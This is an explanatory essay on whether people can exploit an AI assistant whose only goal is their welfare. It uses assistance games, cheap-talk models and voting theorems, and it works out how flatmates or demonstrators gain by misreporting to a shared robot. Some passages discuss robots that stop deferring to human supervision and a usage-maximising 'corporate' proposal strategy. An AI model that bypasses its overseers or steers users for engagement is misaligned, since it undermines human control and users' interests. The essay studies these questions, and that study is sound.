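# Can people exploit an AI whose only goal is their welfare?

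## What exploiting a helpful assistant would mean

A purely helpful assistant is an AI system whose only objective is the welfare of the people it serves. It has no complete list of what those people want, so it has to infer this from what they say and do. AI researchers have modelled such systems mathematically for about a decade. Economists have spent much longer studying the human counterparts, such as parents, charities and welfare offices that give to people they care about, and they often worry that kindness invites abuse. People who expect help may lie about what they need, do less for themselves, or lose the ability to manage alone.

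The worry about exploitation may not apply to a machine. When a lazy nephew lives off his aunt, she ends up with less money. An assistant has no savings, free time or plans of its own, so taking advantage of it seems to leave nobody worse off. If it can be exploited at all, someone else must bear the loss, and identifying who requires a more exact account of what the assistant is doing.

### The assistance game

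*Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, builds the idea from three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them is human behaviour. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts choices, inaction, commands, requests and permissions as behaviour, and even the artifacts and social structures that people have built. This breadth matters because people can influence the machine through anything it treats as evidence. Someone who leaves the dishes in the sink gives a household robot information about what they want done, whether or not they mean to.

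*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its standard formal version, a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now call such games assistance games. A parameter, θ, represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both players observe the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ, so the players differ only in what they know.

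An assistant can share a person's payoff without copying their tastes. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, that a robot which naively imitated someone's morning routine would wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. A robot playing the assistance game would get the coffee ready while the person washed their face.

Most of what follows needs only one round of the game, and Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, set that round out most cleanly:

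1. The human observes θ and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action, but not θ, and responds.
3. Both receive the reward r(human's action, assistant's action; θ).

In their version θ can change from round to round, as a person's wishes do.

### Some game theory, with an alarm clock

The argument also uses a few ideas from game theory, which one example can illustrate. A student has an exam at nine. At bedtime she either sets an alarm or doesn't. Her father is up early, and at half past seven he either goes upstairs to wake her or keeps reading his newspaper. He would rather keep reading, but he cares much more that she sits the exam.

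A *best response* is the action that serves a player best, given what the other does. The father's best response is to wake the student if she hasn't set an alarm, and not to wake her if she has. An *equilibrium* is a pair of plans that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing only their own plan.

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes backward induction, a way to find a believable equilibrium when people move in turn. You work out the best choice at each final decision, take those choices as given, then step back to the decision before. The father moves last, and if his daughter is still asleep he will wake her. She can work this out at bedtime, so she doesn't set the alarm. He could say he will never wake her again, and if she believed him she would set it. But he would still wake her on the day of the exam, and backward induction rules out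 threats that nobody would carry out.

The *first best* is the outcome the altruist would choose if he controlled everyone's actions. Here it is an alarm that rings and a newspaper read in peace. The father doesn't get it, but he would if he had *commitment*, the power to fix his future behaviour in advance, for instance by taking a job that starts at seven. *Blast from the past* (Barczyk and Kredler, 2021), an analysis of gifts from parents to children, notes that much of the literature considers it unrealistic to assume that relatives can commit to future actions.

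*Private information* is what one player knows and the other doesn't. Suppose only the student knows whether the exam is at nine or eleven. Then what she says about it over dinner is also a move in the game. In an assistance game, the private information is θ.

### Steering is not yet exploiting

People adjust their behaviour to an assistant all the time, and much of this is harmless or even helpful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. In Russell's slides, a paperclip is worth 49 cents to the human and a staple 51, but the robot starts out treating every way of splitting a dollar between the two as equally likely.

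If the human thinks only about her own move, she makes two staples, worth $1.02. A robot that takes this at face value infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth $45.90, for a total of $46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Her best response to this robot is therefore to hide her slight preference for staples. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, she makes one of each whenever the paperclip accounts for between 41/92 and 51/92 of the pair's $1 value, roughly 45 to 55 cents.

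If people have no room to steer an assistant, they can be stuck with help they don't want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes out of blocks and interprets each of the person's moves as if they were working alone. In the paper's example, if the robot starts out assigning more than two-thirds probability to the wrong shape, no move by the person can stop it from building that shape. A robot avoids this problem if it expects the person to act partly to inform it.

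Exploitation is narrower than steering. It means changing what one says or does because of how the helper will respond, so that one gains *while the helper does worse by its own objective*. The woman with the staples changed her behaviour to influence the robot, but she did not exploit it, because its objective, which is her reward, rose by $4.08. Receiving a lot of help isn't exploitation by this definition either. Sescon draws a similar line for human givers, at the point where the altruist's loss exceeds the cost of the gift they meant to make.

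When one assistant serves one person and shares that person's goal, the second half of the test is very hard to meet, because any gain for the person is also a gain for the assistant's objective. For this reason, the human has no incentive to lie in the variants of the game that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines. Exploitation is possible only if the assistant's objective includes something besides what this person wants now.

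### Who loses

The most obvious victims are other people who share the assistant. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that serves several humans with different payoffs and tries to maximise the sum of those payoffs. They draw on impossibility theorems from voting theory, which suggest that the humans may behave strategically and so make their payoffs harder to learn. If two siblings share a robot and one exaggerates how much a tidy room matters to him, the robot spends an hour on his room that would have done more good in his sister's. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the economic term "externality" for the damage from self-serving misreports, meaning harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it.

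A person's later self can lose too. A student who gets an assistant to write every essay has what she wants this term but may be unable to write one next year. Whether this is exploitation depends on the assistant's objective. If the objective is what she would choose now, there is no loss under the test, but if it is her welfare over time, she has gained at the expense of that objective. Russell's first principle is about preferences, and he acknowledges that this leaves a gap, because preferences change and a designer must decide whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. He also warns of a humanity of "lotus eaters", enfeebled as machines take over running civilisation. Economists have also treated one person as several players, and Barczyk and Kredler mention models of saving in which an impatient saver plays against future versions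 of himself.

The remaining party who might be exploited is whoever pays for the assistant. Benavoli and colleagues give a similar example. An online retailer's employee, helped by an AI system, has to decide how to respond to a customer who may be lying about a defect. The employee can refund the customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back and inspect it. If the item cost ten euros and works, an immediate refund gives the liar ten euros of the retailer's money. The AI in that example serves the retailer, so the lie is ordinary fraud by an outsider. The harder case is an assistant that serves the customer while the retailer pays. By the test above, wasting the retailer's money is exploitation only if the retailer's interests are part of the assistant's objective, or if the money would otherwise have bought help for someone the assistant serves. A payer whom the designers left out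 of the objective can still lose a great deal, and the assistant has no reason to prevent it.

### How it works

*Misreporting* means stating or acting out preferences other than one's own. It depends on private information. The sibling who exaggerates how much he minds a messy room succeeds because the robot can't observe how much he really minds. He can also exaggerate without words, for example by sighing when he sees a sock on the floor.

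*Doing less for oneself* involves no falsehood. The student who sets no alarm really is asleep at half past seven, and her father is not mistaken about anything that matters. She has arranged the facts so that his best response is the one she wants. Economists call this general problem the Samaritan's dilemma.

*Presenting a crisis* means doing so little for oneself that the helper can no longer refuse. Barczyk and Kredler describe a parent who considers giving a child enough money, once, to live independently from then on. The child could spend it all and come back, and the altruistic parent could not then say no. Foreseeing this, the parent never makes the gift, which may leave the child worse off as well. They call this the Prodigal-Son Dilemma. *Altruism and Time Consistency: The Economics of Fait Accompli* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) shows more generally how one party can "free ride"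 on another's concern, and its examples include a welfare office and its client. With an AI assistant, one member of a household might leave a tax return until the last night, so that everyone else's requests have to wait.

These routes require different remedies. A perfect lie detector would stop misreporting, but it wouldn't help with the alarm clock or the tax return, because in those cases the need is real by the time the helper learns of it.

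### An assistant is not a donor

Most of the theory of exploited kindness concerns human givers, who have needs of their own. In *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, Dijkstra (2002) writes the altruist's objective as W(U₀, U₁), which rises with both the altruist's own payoff U₀ and the beneficiary's payoff U₁. In Dijkstra's version of the Samaritan's dilemma, each unit of the gift lowers U₀ by one unit. The beneficiary cares only about U₁, so the two disagree about how large the gift should be, and the beneficiary has a reason to manipulate its size.

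Barczyk and Kredler's model shows where a giver stops. A parent with wealth yₚ gives an amount g to a child with wealth yₖ until

u′(yₚ − g) = α u′(yₖ + g),

where u′ is the value of one more unit of consumption and α is the weight the parent puts on the child. Take logarithmic utility, so that u′ is one divided by consumption, and let α be one half. A parent with 90 then gives 10 to a child with 30, which leaves them with 80 and 40. To a child who already has 45 the same parent gives nothing.

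For a pure assistant, the left-hand side of this equation has a different meaning. The assistant has no consumption of its own to give up, as a parent does, so the left-hand side measures only the good that the same help could have done elsewhere. If one person has the assistant to themselves and help is plentiful, this is zero. The assistant then helps until more help does no good, and the two have nothing to disagree about because U₁ is its whole objective. If two people share ten hours of its work, giving one of them a sixth hour means the other loses the good that a fifth hour would have done.

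An assistant with no stake of its own can't be the most familiar victim of exploitation, but it also lacks the limit that self-interest puts on giving. The parent in the example stops giving at a point set partly by the parent's own appetite, and exaggerating a need won't move a stingy parent far unless it really persuades them. A pure assistant stops only where someone else's need, or the person's own future, weighs more, so preventing exploitation depends on how well it can judge those. Punishment can't easily replace the missing limit. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruism often entails exploitability, partly because altruists may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. A pure assistant has even less to gain from punishing, since the penalty falls on someone whose welfare is its objective.

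Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a related contrast with the economics of employment. Employees' goals differ from their employer's because employees have desires of their own, whereas the robot in an assistance game goes wrong only because it doesn't know what the human wants. This is true of the robot in the model, but Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool. A commercial assistant costs money to run and answers to a company that wants to recover some of that money, so it falls somewhere between the pure helper and the father with his newspaper.

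## Why one person usually gains nothing by deceiving it

A woman has an assistant to herself, and it is about to cook her dinner from a list of dishes it knows. Write u(a, θ) for how much she enjoys dish a when her tastes are θ. The assistant doesn't know θ, but its only aim is to make u(a, θ) as large as it can. If she describes her tastes truthfully and it believes her, it cooks d(θ), the dish on the list with the highest value of u(a, θ). If she pretends to have other tastes, θ′, it cooks d(θ′) instead. That dish was on the list all along, so

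u(d(θ′), θ) ≤ u(d(θ), θ),

and no lie gets her a better dinner than the truth. The proof needs no lie detector, and no conscience on her part.

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it requires no sacrifice and commits nobody to anything. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides by Wolitzky (2024), gives the general condition for fully honest cheap talk, which is that no speaker prefers the response the listener would give to a different speaker who told the truth. This condition always holds when the speaker and listener want the same thing.

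A person and her assistant can still fail to communicate. If the assistant ignores everything she says, she has no reason to tell the truth, and if her words carry no information, the assistant is right to ignore them. Wolitzky calls this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. So she can't do better by lying than by telling a truth the assistant believes, but they aren't guaranteed to understand each other.

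The proof assumes that the assistant's goal is exactly hers, that it understands her words as she means them, and that she can describe her tastes fully. It also assumes that the assistant serves only her. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the game is no longer fully cooperative when there are several people.

### The same result in a fuller model

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved a version of this result for the assistance game in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), and Benavoli and colleagues extended the analysis in December 2025. They treat the assistance game as a signalling game, in which the human's move is a message to the robot. Her message is a set of choices between pairs of options. For example, she might choose a risotto with 6.5 measures of butter over one with 3.5. The robot uses these choices to calculate how probable each possible set of tastes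 is.

It then considers something new, say a recipe she hasn't tried. It can choose the new recipe, choose her usual one, or defer, which means proposing the new recipe and letting her accept or refuse.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that sending the honest message is always the human's best choice in this model, because the robot is trying to maximise her payoff. The model assumes that she has a single utility function, that both players know the probabilities of her possible tastes and mistakes, that the robot reasons perfectly, and that sending a message doesn't itself lower her payoff. For each pair of options, she can name either one or say that she can't tell them apart, so n pairs allow 3ⁿ messages, only one of which is honest.

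Deceiving the robot gains her little, largely because it can let her choose. Suppose her usual risotto is worth 10 to her, and the robot thinks the new recipe is equally likely to be worth 6 or 16. Cooking the new one gives 11 on average and cooking the usual one gives 10. If the robot lets her choose, she takes the better of the two each time, which averages 13. A robot that is unsure what she wants therefore leaves the final decision to her, so she can get the dish she prefers without lying first.

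Real people make mistakes, and Benavoli and colleagues model this in two ways. In one, random noise affects the person's choices, so she sometimes picks the worse option, most often when the two are close. In the other, she can't distinguish options whose values differ by less than a threshold, and says so. Mistakes make deferring less attractive. If she picks wrongly with probability q, deferring in the risotto example is worth 13 − 5q, and the robot should stop deferring once q exceeds 0.4. If the robot already knew that the new recipe was worth 16, deferring could only add the risk of her mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that a robot must represent its own uncertainty to stay under a fallible human's supervision. In their 1,000 simulations, with 30 noisy choices in each message, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes, as an ordinary neural network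 does, never deferred.

Noise also produces an exception to the honesty result, because it can make what she picks differ from what she would enjoy. Suppose she would enjoy the new recipe more, but noise will make her turn it down tonight. Benavoli and colleagues note that if she knows this in advance, her best message is one that leads the robot to rank the usual recipe higher too. They argue that this strategy would not be optimal when the game repeats, because it depends on the particular noise that occurs, but they leave the proof to future work.

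Messages may also take time and effort. Benavoli and colleagues penalise each message in proportion to its length, and add a further penalty when the robot defers. In the risotto example, deferring is then worthwhile only if the extra question lowers her payoff by less than 2. A robot with no uncertainty never defers once messages are penalised, even to a human who makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for communicating. The penalty gives the human a reason to say less but not to lie, because a lie carries the same penalty as a true message of the same length.

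The result holds only if the robot looks for her best option. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the robot proposes whatever she is most likely to accept, and they note that companies that charge by use earn more from frequent interaction. If such a robot knew her tastes exactly, it might offer any recipe even slightly better than her usual one. If it relied on her to say how good her usual recipe was, she would have a reason to exaggerate, as a job applicant might exaggerate a rival offer.

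### An assistant that looks after her later self

Now suppose the assistant cares about her welfare over time, while she cares about this morning. It wakes her between 7:00 and 8:40. The best time for her day as a whole depends on how well she slept, which only she knows. As far as the assistant can tell, every moment in those 100 minutes is equally likely to be best. When it asks her, she always wants to be woken five minutes later than the best time.

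If the assistant believed her, she would add five minutes to the truth, and if it learned to subtract five, she would add ten. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct her reports, which leaves the question of how much information they can still give the assistant.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) answers this for a general speaker and listener. On a scale where the 100 minutes run from 0 to 1, let m be the best time for her and y the time the assistant chooses. The assistant's payoff is −(y − m)² and hers is −(y − m − b)², where b is her bias, here 0.05. In every equilibrium she reveals only which of several intervals m lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, though the theorem itself was correct.

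Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, derives the intervals for this case. Call their boundaries a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to 1. If the assistant learns only that m lies in a certain interval, its best choice is the midpoint. When m falls exactly on a boundary aᵢ, she must be indifferent between the two neighbouring midpoints, since otherwise she would change her message for some values of m close by. Her preferred time, aᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between those midpoints, which works out as

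aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. With N intervals, these extra lengths add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than 1, the length of the whole scale, to leave room for the first interval. The most messages she can usefully send is therefore the largest N that meets this condition.

- **b = 0.** There is no limit on N. She wants what the assistant wants for her, and she can tell it the exact time.
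- **b = 0.05, or five minutes.** Three intervals need 0.6 and four would need 1.2, so she has three messages. They cover 13, 33 and 53 minutes, and amount to saying that she slept well, so-so or badly. The assistant wakes her at 7:07, 7:30 or 8:13.
- **b = 0.25, or 25 minutes.** Two intervals would need exactly 1, which leaves no room for the first. Nothing she says is informative, and the assistant wakes her at 7:50 every day.

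The intervals are shortest at the early end. If she needs little extra sleep, she can say so fairly precisely, because nobody with her bias has much reason to pretend that. Jiang describes a similar finding by Morgan and Stocken that stock analysts, some of whom have a motive to talk shares up, can be credible when they give bad news even if they aren't when they give good news.

Vagueness hurts both sides. With a five-minute bias, the assistant typically misses the best time by about 13 minutes (the square root of the average squared miss), and she typically misses her preferred time by about 14. If she could bind herself to tell the truth, the assistant would hit the best time exactly and she would miss her preferred time by only five minutes. With a 25-minute bias, she misses it by about 38 minutes, compared with 25 if she were honest.

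A person therefore gains by lying to a paternalistic assistant only if the assistant is credulous. She then gets five more minutes in bed every morning but has a worse afternoon, which is exploitation if the assistant's objective is her welfare over time. Once the assistant understands her motives, she still has a reason to mislead it on any given morning, but on average she would be better off if she couldn't.

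She will still report some facts truthfully despite the conflict. Suppose the right time depends only on which of four trains she has to catch, and is always 7:00, 7:25, 7:50 or 8:15. With a five-minute bias, she tells the truth even to a credulous assistant, because naming the next train would give her 25 extra minutes and she wants only five. Wolitzky works through an example of this kind with a bias of 3/16, which is about 19 minutes here. With that bias she gains by lying, since 25 extra minutes suit her better than none.

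Comparisons can also be credible when the speaker has a reason to exaggerate. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, wants only to sell one of them, and doesn't mind which. The buyer can't trust the seller's praise, but can trust a statement about which good is better, and that statement raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, someone who wants more help with everything than is good for her could still say truthfully which of two chores she finds harder, provided she gains equally from help with either.

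People also seem to be more honest than the model predicts. In laboratory versions of the game summarised in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), people passed on less information as preferences diverged, but often more than the most informative equilibrium allows. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a theoretical study of cheap talk with learning algorithms, shows that no equilibrium can be learnt when preferences differ, and that payoffs can exceed those of the best equilibrium. The equilibrium describes her incentives well, but is less reliable for predicting what she will say.

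### Overstating to an assistant that misreads

Suppose the assistant wakes everyone five minutes earlier than they ask, because most people ask to sleep too long. This woman doesn't, so if she names the time that is best for her, it wakes her five minutes too early. She can correct this error by falsely naming a time five minutes later. She then wakes at the best time, which also serves the assistant's goal better, so she hasn't exploited it.

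If an assistant discounts requests to guard against exaggeration, some honest people will learn to exaggerate to offset the discount. The assistant can't tell their requests from greedy ones. If its designers later remove the discount, these people will mislead it out of habit until they or the assistant adjust.

Sometimes the person has nothing to overstate with. In the block-building game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, one shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the first shape has to place a block at the side. A person who wants the second can start with either move. Suppose the robot takes each move literally. If it gave the first shape probability p beforehand, then after seeing a side block it gives that shape probability

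2p / (1 + p).

If p was 0.2, this comes to one third, and the robot still builds the wrong shape. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because the side block would be a perfectly rational move for either shape.

A robot that expects to be taught takes a first block on the side as a clear sign that the person wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have started on top to avoid ambiguity. Starting on top would lose that person nothing, since both opening moves work equally well for the second shape.

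Researchers disagree about whether robots should assume that people are teaching them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) contains a proof that a robot which expects teaching from a person who isn't teaching always does worse than a robot which takes a teaching person literally. On this view, taking people literally is the safer mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot which expects teaching responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control even when its model of them is inaccurate.

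The block game partly supports both sides. Someone who wants the second shape and has never thought about how the robot interprets her will start at the side half the time, and a robot that expects teaching will then put its own block in the wrong place. But she can learn to start on top, whereas a person who wants a shape to which a literal robot assigns a low probability has no such remedy.

Designers can also lead the robot to misread people by asking the wrong kind of question. Developers of language models commonly show people two answers and make them pick one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between options she can't rank will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently on another day. She isn't trying to steer the robot, and letting her say that she can't rank the two options would avoid the problem.

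### Teaching isn't deceit

A person may also give a literally false answer because the question leaves no room for the full truth. Suppose a robot making risotto for a woman asks her only whether she prefers 30 grams of butter or 60. It thinks her ideal amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 grams. An honest "60" would mean that her ideal is above 45, so the robot would use 72.5 grams, the middle of the remaining range. An honest "30" would lead it to use 22.5. If her ideal is 46, the honest answer gets her 26.5 grams too much and the false one gets her 23.5 grams too little, so she does better by saying 30.

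The honesty result of Benavoli and colleagues holds when both options are fixed in advance and the final decision belongs to a human who makes no mistakes. It can fail, though without causing harm, when a few answers from the human also determine what the robot proposes.

The staples and paperclips example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues works the same way. A paperclip is worth 49 cents to the person. If she made two staples, the robot's average estimate of that value would be 25 cents, but making one of each raises it to 50. She would never make one of each if she were working alone, but doing so here gives the robot a much more accurate belief.

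Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a larger problem. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. In one condition, the human behaved like an expert, heading for the best area and staying there. In the other, the human chose a route that would inform the robot, which in their example meant visiting two good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the instructive routes led to better results on every measure. Because the human was a program, the experiment shows what a capable teacher could achieve but provides little evidence of how often real users teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach.

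A teacher and a liar both choose their messages with the response in mind, but a liar benefits when the listener is wrong and a teacher benefits when the listener is right. One practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would lose anything if the assistant found out exactly how she chooses her answers. In the butter example she would lose nothing, because the assistant would do even better. It would realise that "30" covers ideals slightly above 45, and if both kept adjusting, the dividing line would settle at 50, which is the best result one such question can give. In the alarm example she would lose the extra five minutes, so she has a reason to hide her method.

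Teaching is also difficult because the person and the assistant must agree on what the signals mean. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a human and an assistant who share a goal but have no common language, so each human action has to both be useful and carry a message. In the long run, their learning methods earn about 63% of the reward that the best pair of plans would have earned. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same. *The Algorithmic Advantage* cites earlier work in which players with identical interests got stuck with a poor language. A person whose assistant shares her goal may lose a good deal to misunderstanding, even though she has nothing to gain from deceit.

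### Defer or override

In the alarm case, the assistant's designer has two options, and both have drawbacks. The assistant could treat the woman's present wish as final and wake her when she asks. She would then have no reason to lie, and it would learn exactly what she wants, but it would neglect her welfare that afternoon. If it instead serves her welfare over time, she distorts the truth a little and it decides on poor information.

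The Crawford and Sobel model quantifies this. The table shows the typical gap, in minutes, between when she wakes and when it would be best for her to wake.

| Extra time she wants | Assistant asks, then decides | She sets the alarm | Same time every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| 5 minutes | 13 | 5 | 29 |
| 25 minutes | 29 | 25 | 29 |

The assistant serves even her long-run welfare better by letting her set the alarm than by asking her and then overruling her. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that someone in charge prefers handing a decision to a better-informed subordinate over asking for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. In the alarm example, letting her decide is better than fixing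 the time as long as her bias is below about 29 minutes.

The case for deference is weaker where harm builds up, because the model treats each morning separately. A person who loses a skill through constant help may be worse off for years because of today's choice. The bias can also be far larger than 29 minutes on this scale, as when a gambler asks for help placing one more bet. The assistant also has to estimate the bias, and it may overrule someone who never had one.

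Between the two extremes, it could let her choose within limits. If she wants an extra 25 minutes, letting her set any time up to 8:15 reduces the typical miss to about 20 minutes, better than any entry in the table's last row. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) examines a harder case, in which the person in charge knows which situations are possible but not how likely each is. Predictable rules then essentially reduce to full discretion or a fixed decision. A random rule does better. It sets a default but sometimes, by chance, lets the other party choose from a higher range. People might not want to buy an assistant that decides at random each morning whether they can sleep in.

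Any such arrangement also requires the assistant not to override her choice. Wolitzky notes that this separates delegation from cheap talk, where the listener can't commit to a rule. When a woman with a 25-minute bias sets her alarm for 7:30, she reveals that 7:05 would be better for her. An assistant that cares only about her welfare over time has good reason to wake her at 7:05, and once she expects that, she has a reason to lie again.

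## How several people sharing an assistant gain by misreporting

Ada, Ben and Carol share a flat, and an assistant sets the heating for all three. Ada is most comfortable at 18 degrees, Ben at 19 and Carol at 23. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the room's temperature and their ideal, and the assistant aims to minimise the sum of the three losses. It asks each person to name an ideal between 15 and 25 degrees and assumes the answers are true. The average of the three ideals minimises this sum, so if everyone is honest, the assistant sets the heating to 20 degrees.

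Ada can do better by saying 15, which lowers the average to 19 and her loss from 4 to 1. Carol is now colder, so she says 25, which brings the room up to 19.7. Ben prefers 19, so he lowers his answer to 17, which brings the room back to 19. The adjusting stops there because Ada would have to say 12 to get her 18 degrees and Carol would have to say 37 to get her 23, and the assistant accepts neither.

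| | Ideal | Report in equilibrium | Loss if all are honest (20°) | Loss in equilibrium (19°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 18 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 19 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol | 23 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Total | | | 14 | 17 |

This is the only equilibrium. Anyone who finds the room too warm must be saying 15, and anyone who finds it too cold must be saying 25, since otherwise they would change their report. If the room were at 21 degrees, for example, Ada and Ben would both be saying 15 and Carol 25, which averages 18.3, not 21. Every other temperature except 19 leads to the same kind of contradiction.

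With one person, the assistant picked the dish with the highest u(a, θ), so no lie could get her a better one. With two people, it picks the option that maximises u₁(a, θ₁) + u₂(a, θ₂). If the second person is honest, the first can't raise this total by lying, because the truth already leads to the highest total available. But a lie can raise u₁ if u₂ falls by at least as much. Such a lie exploits the assistant unless the options chosen with and without it have the same total, because the liar gains while the total falls.

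A lie can reduce the group's total loss. When Carol responds to Ada's 15 by reporting 25, the loss drops from 17 to 14.3 because her exaggeration partly cancels Ada's. But the assistant can't undo the rest of the damage by working out everyone's strategy. Given what Ben and Carol report in equilibrium, Ada would report 15 if her ideal were 19 or anything lower, so the assistant can't tell from her report which of these is her ideal.

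The flatmates don't need to know each other's tastes to gain by misreporting. Each only has to name a lower number when the room is too warm and a higher one when it is too cold. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that not knowing other people's preferences might weaken the incentive to manipulate, but warns that designers often can't rely on this.

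### What Gibbard's theorems rule out

Averaging might be a bad rule, but two theorems from the 1970s show that few rules are what economists call *strategyproof*, meaning that honest reporting is best for each person whatever the others do.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that accept every possible ranking of the options from each voter and always pick exactly one winner. If at least three options can win under such a rule, and no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

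Gibbard's theorem is broader and covers any procedure in which each person chooses an action, such as a ranking, score or bid, and the actions together determine the outcome without chance. Suppose that at least three outcomes are possible and that everyone, whatever their preferences, has an action that is best for them regardless of what the others do. Then one person can bring about any of the possible outcomes alone.

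*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* explains that in a strategyproof rule, the other people's reports determine a menu for each person, and the rule gives each person their favourite item on it. Nobody can enlarge their own menu, so nobody has a reason to lie. When three people vote between two films, each person's menu contains both films if the other two disagree, and only the film those two chose if they agree. But everyone has to get the same film. Once there are three films and people can rank them in any order, the only menus that always ensure this are those of a dictatorship, in which one person chooses from all the films and everyone else's menu contains only that person's choice.

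The theorems show only that someone can gain by lying in at least one situation, not how common such situations are. Suppose three flatmates each vote for a dinner, and a random draw settles any tie. One of them values sushi most, then curry, then pizza, and her three values add up to 1. If the others vote for curry and pizza, a vote for sushi produces a three-way tie, which is worth a third to her on average. If she votes for curry instead, curry wins, so she gains by lying whenever curry is worth more than a third to her. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that one third of all possible sets of values are open to manipulation in a vote of this kind. This figure is a share of possible tastes and doesn't measure how often real voters would be in such a position.

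The theorems also assume that people may have any preferences at all. But each flatmate has one ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Strategyproof rules exist for preferences like these, such as choosing the middle report.

### Showing instead of telling

In two 2020 papers, Fickinger and colleagues examined whether a robot is harder to fool if it watches people rather than asking them. In their multi-principal assistance game, one robot serves N people. In most of their analysis the robot maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, though it could instead maximise the payoff of the worst-off person.

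They concentrate on a version in which people teach by demonstration:

1. Each person performs the task, producing a path, which is a list of the situations they were in and what they did.
2. The robot sees all the paths and infers what people want.
3. The robot acts, and everyone receives their own payoff from what it does.

There are finitely many situations, actions and steps, and therefore finitely many paths. This makes the whole process a procedure of the kind Gibbard studied, in which the paths are the actions people choose and the robot's behaviour is the outcome. Because a robot may also act at random, Fickinger and colleagues use an extension that Gibbard published in 1978. Roughly, it shows that if everyone always has a best demonstration regardless of what the others do, the robot must in effect be drawing lots between two kinds of procedure. In one, only two fixed outcomes are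 possible. In the other, a single person chooses from a set of outcomes or lotteries, and nobody else has any influence. (The exact theorem ignores demonstrations that are best only for isolated, knife-edge preferences.)

A robot would satisfy the theorem if it tossed a coin each morning to choose between letting Ada decide everything and holding a vote between two fixed plans, but few households would want such a robot. The result holds when people care much less about the demonstration itself than about what the robot does later. If faking the demonstration would itself leave them worse off, they have a reason not to fake it.

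Fickinger and colleagues show that people can feasibly calculate how to manipulate one common family of learning methods. Some researchers have hoped that this would be too hard, as it can be in elections. These methods describe a path by its feature counts, such as the number of minutes spent in each room. The robot assumes that people pursue their goals with some random error, pools all the demonstrations, and finds the goals that make those demonstrations most probable. The robot's expected feature counts then equal the average feature counts in the demonstrations.

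So the robot is averaging, just as the heating assistant did, and the best lie has the same form. Let f* be the feature counts a person wants from the robot. She should demonstrate a path whose counts are as close as possible to

N f* − (the sum of everyone else's counts).

Ben used this formula to get 3 × 19 − (15 + 25) = 17 for the heating. If Ada and Ben share a robot, and she wants it to spend 60% of its time in the garden while he demonstrates 20%, she should demonstrate 2 × 60 − 20 = 100%. If the formula gives a physically impossible demonstration, she has to find the nearest possible path. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the tests it took very little time. She does need to know or guess what the others will demonstrate.

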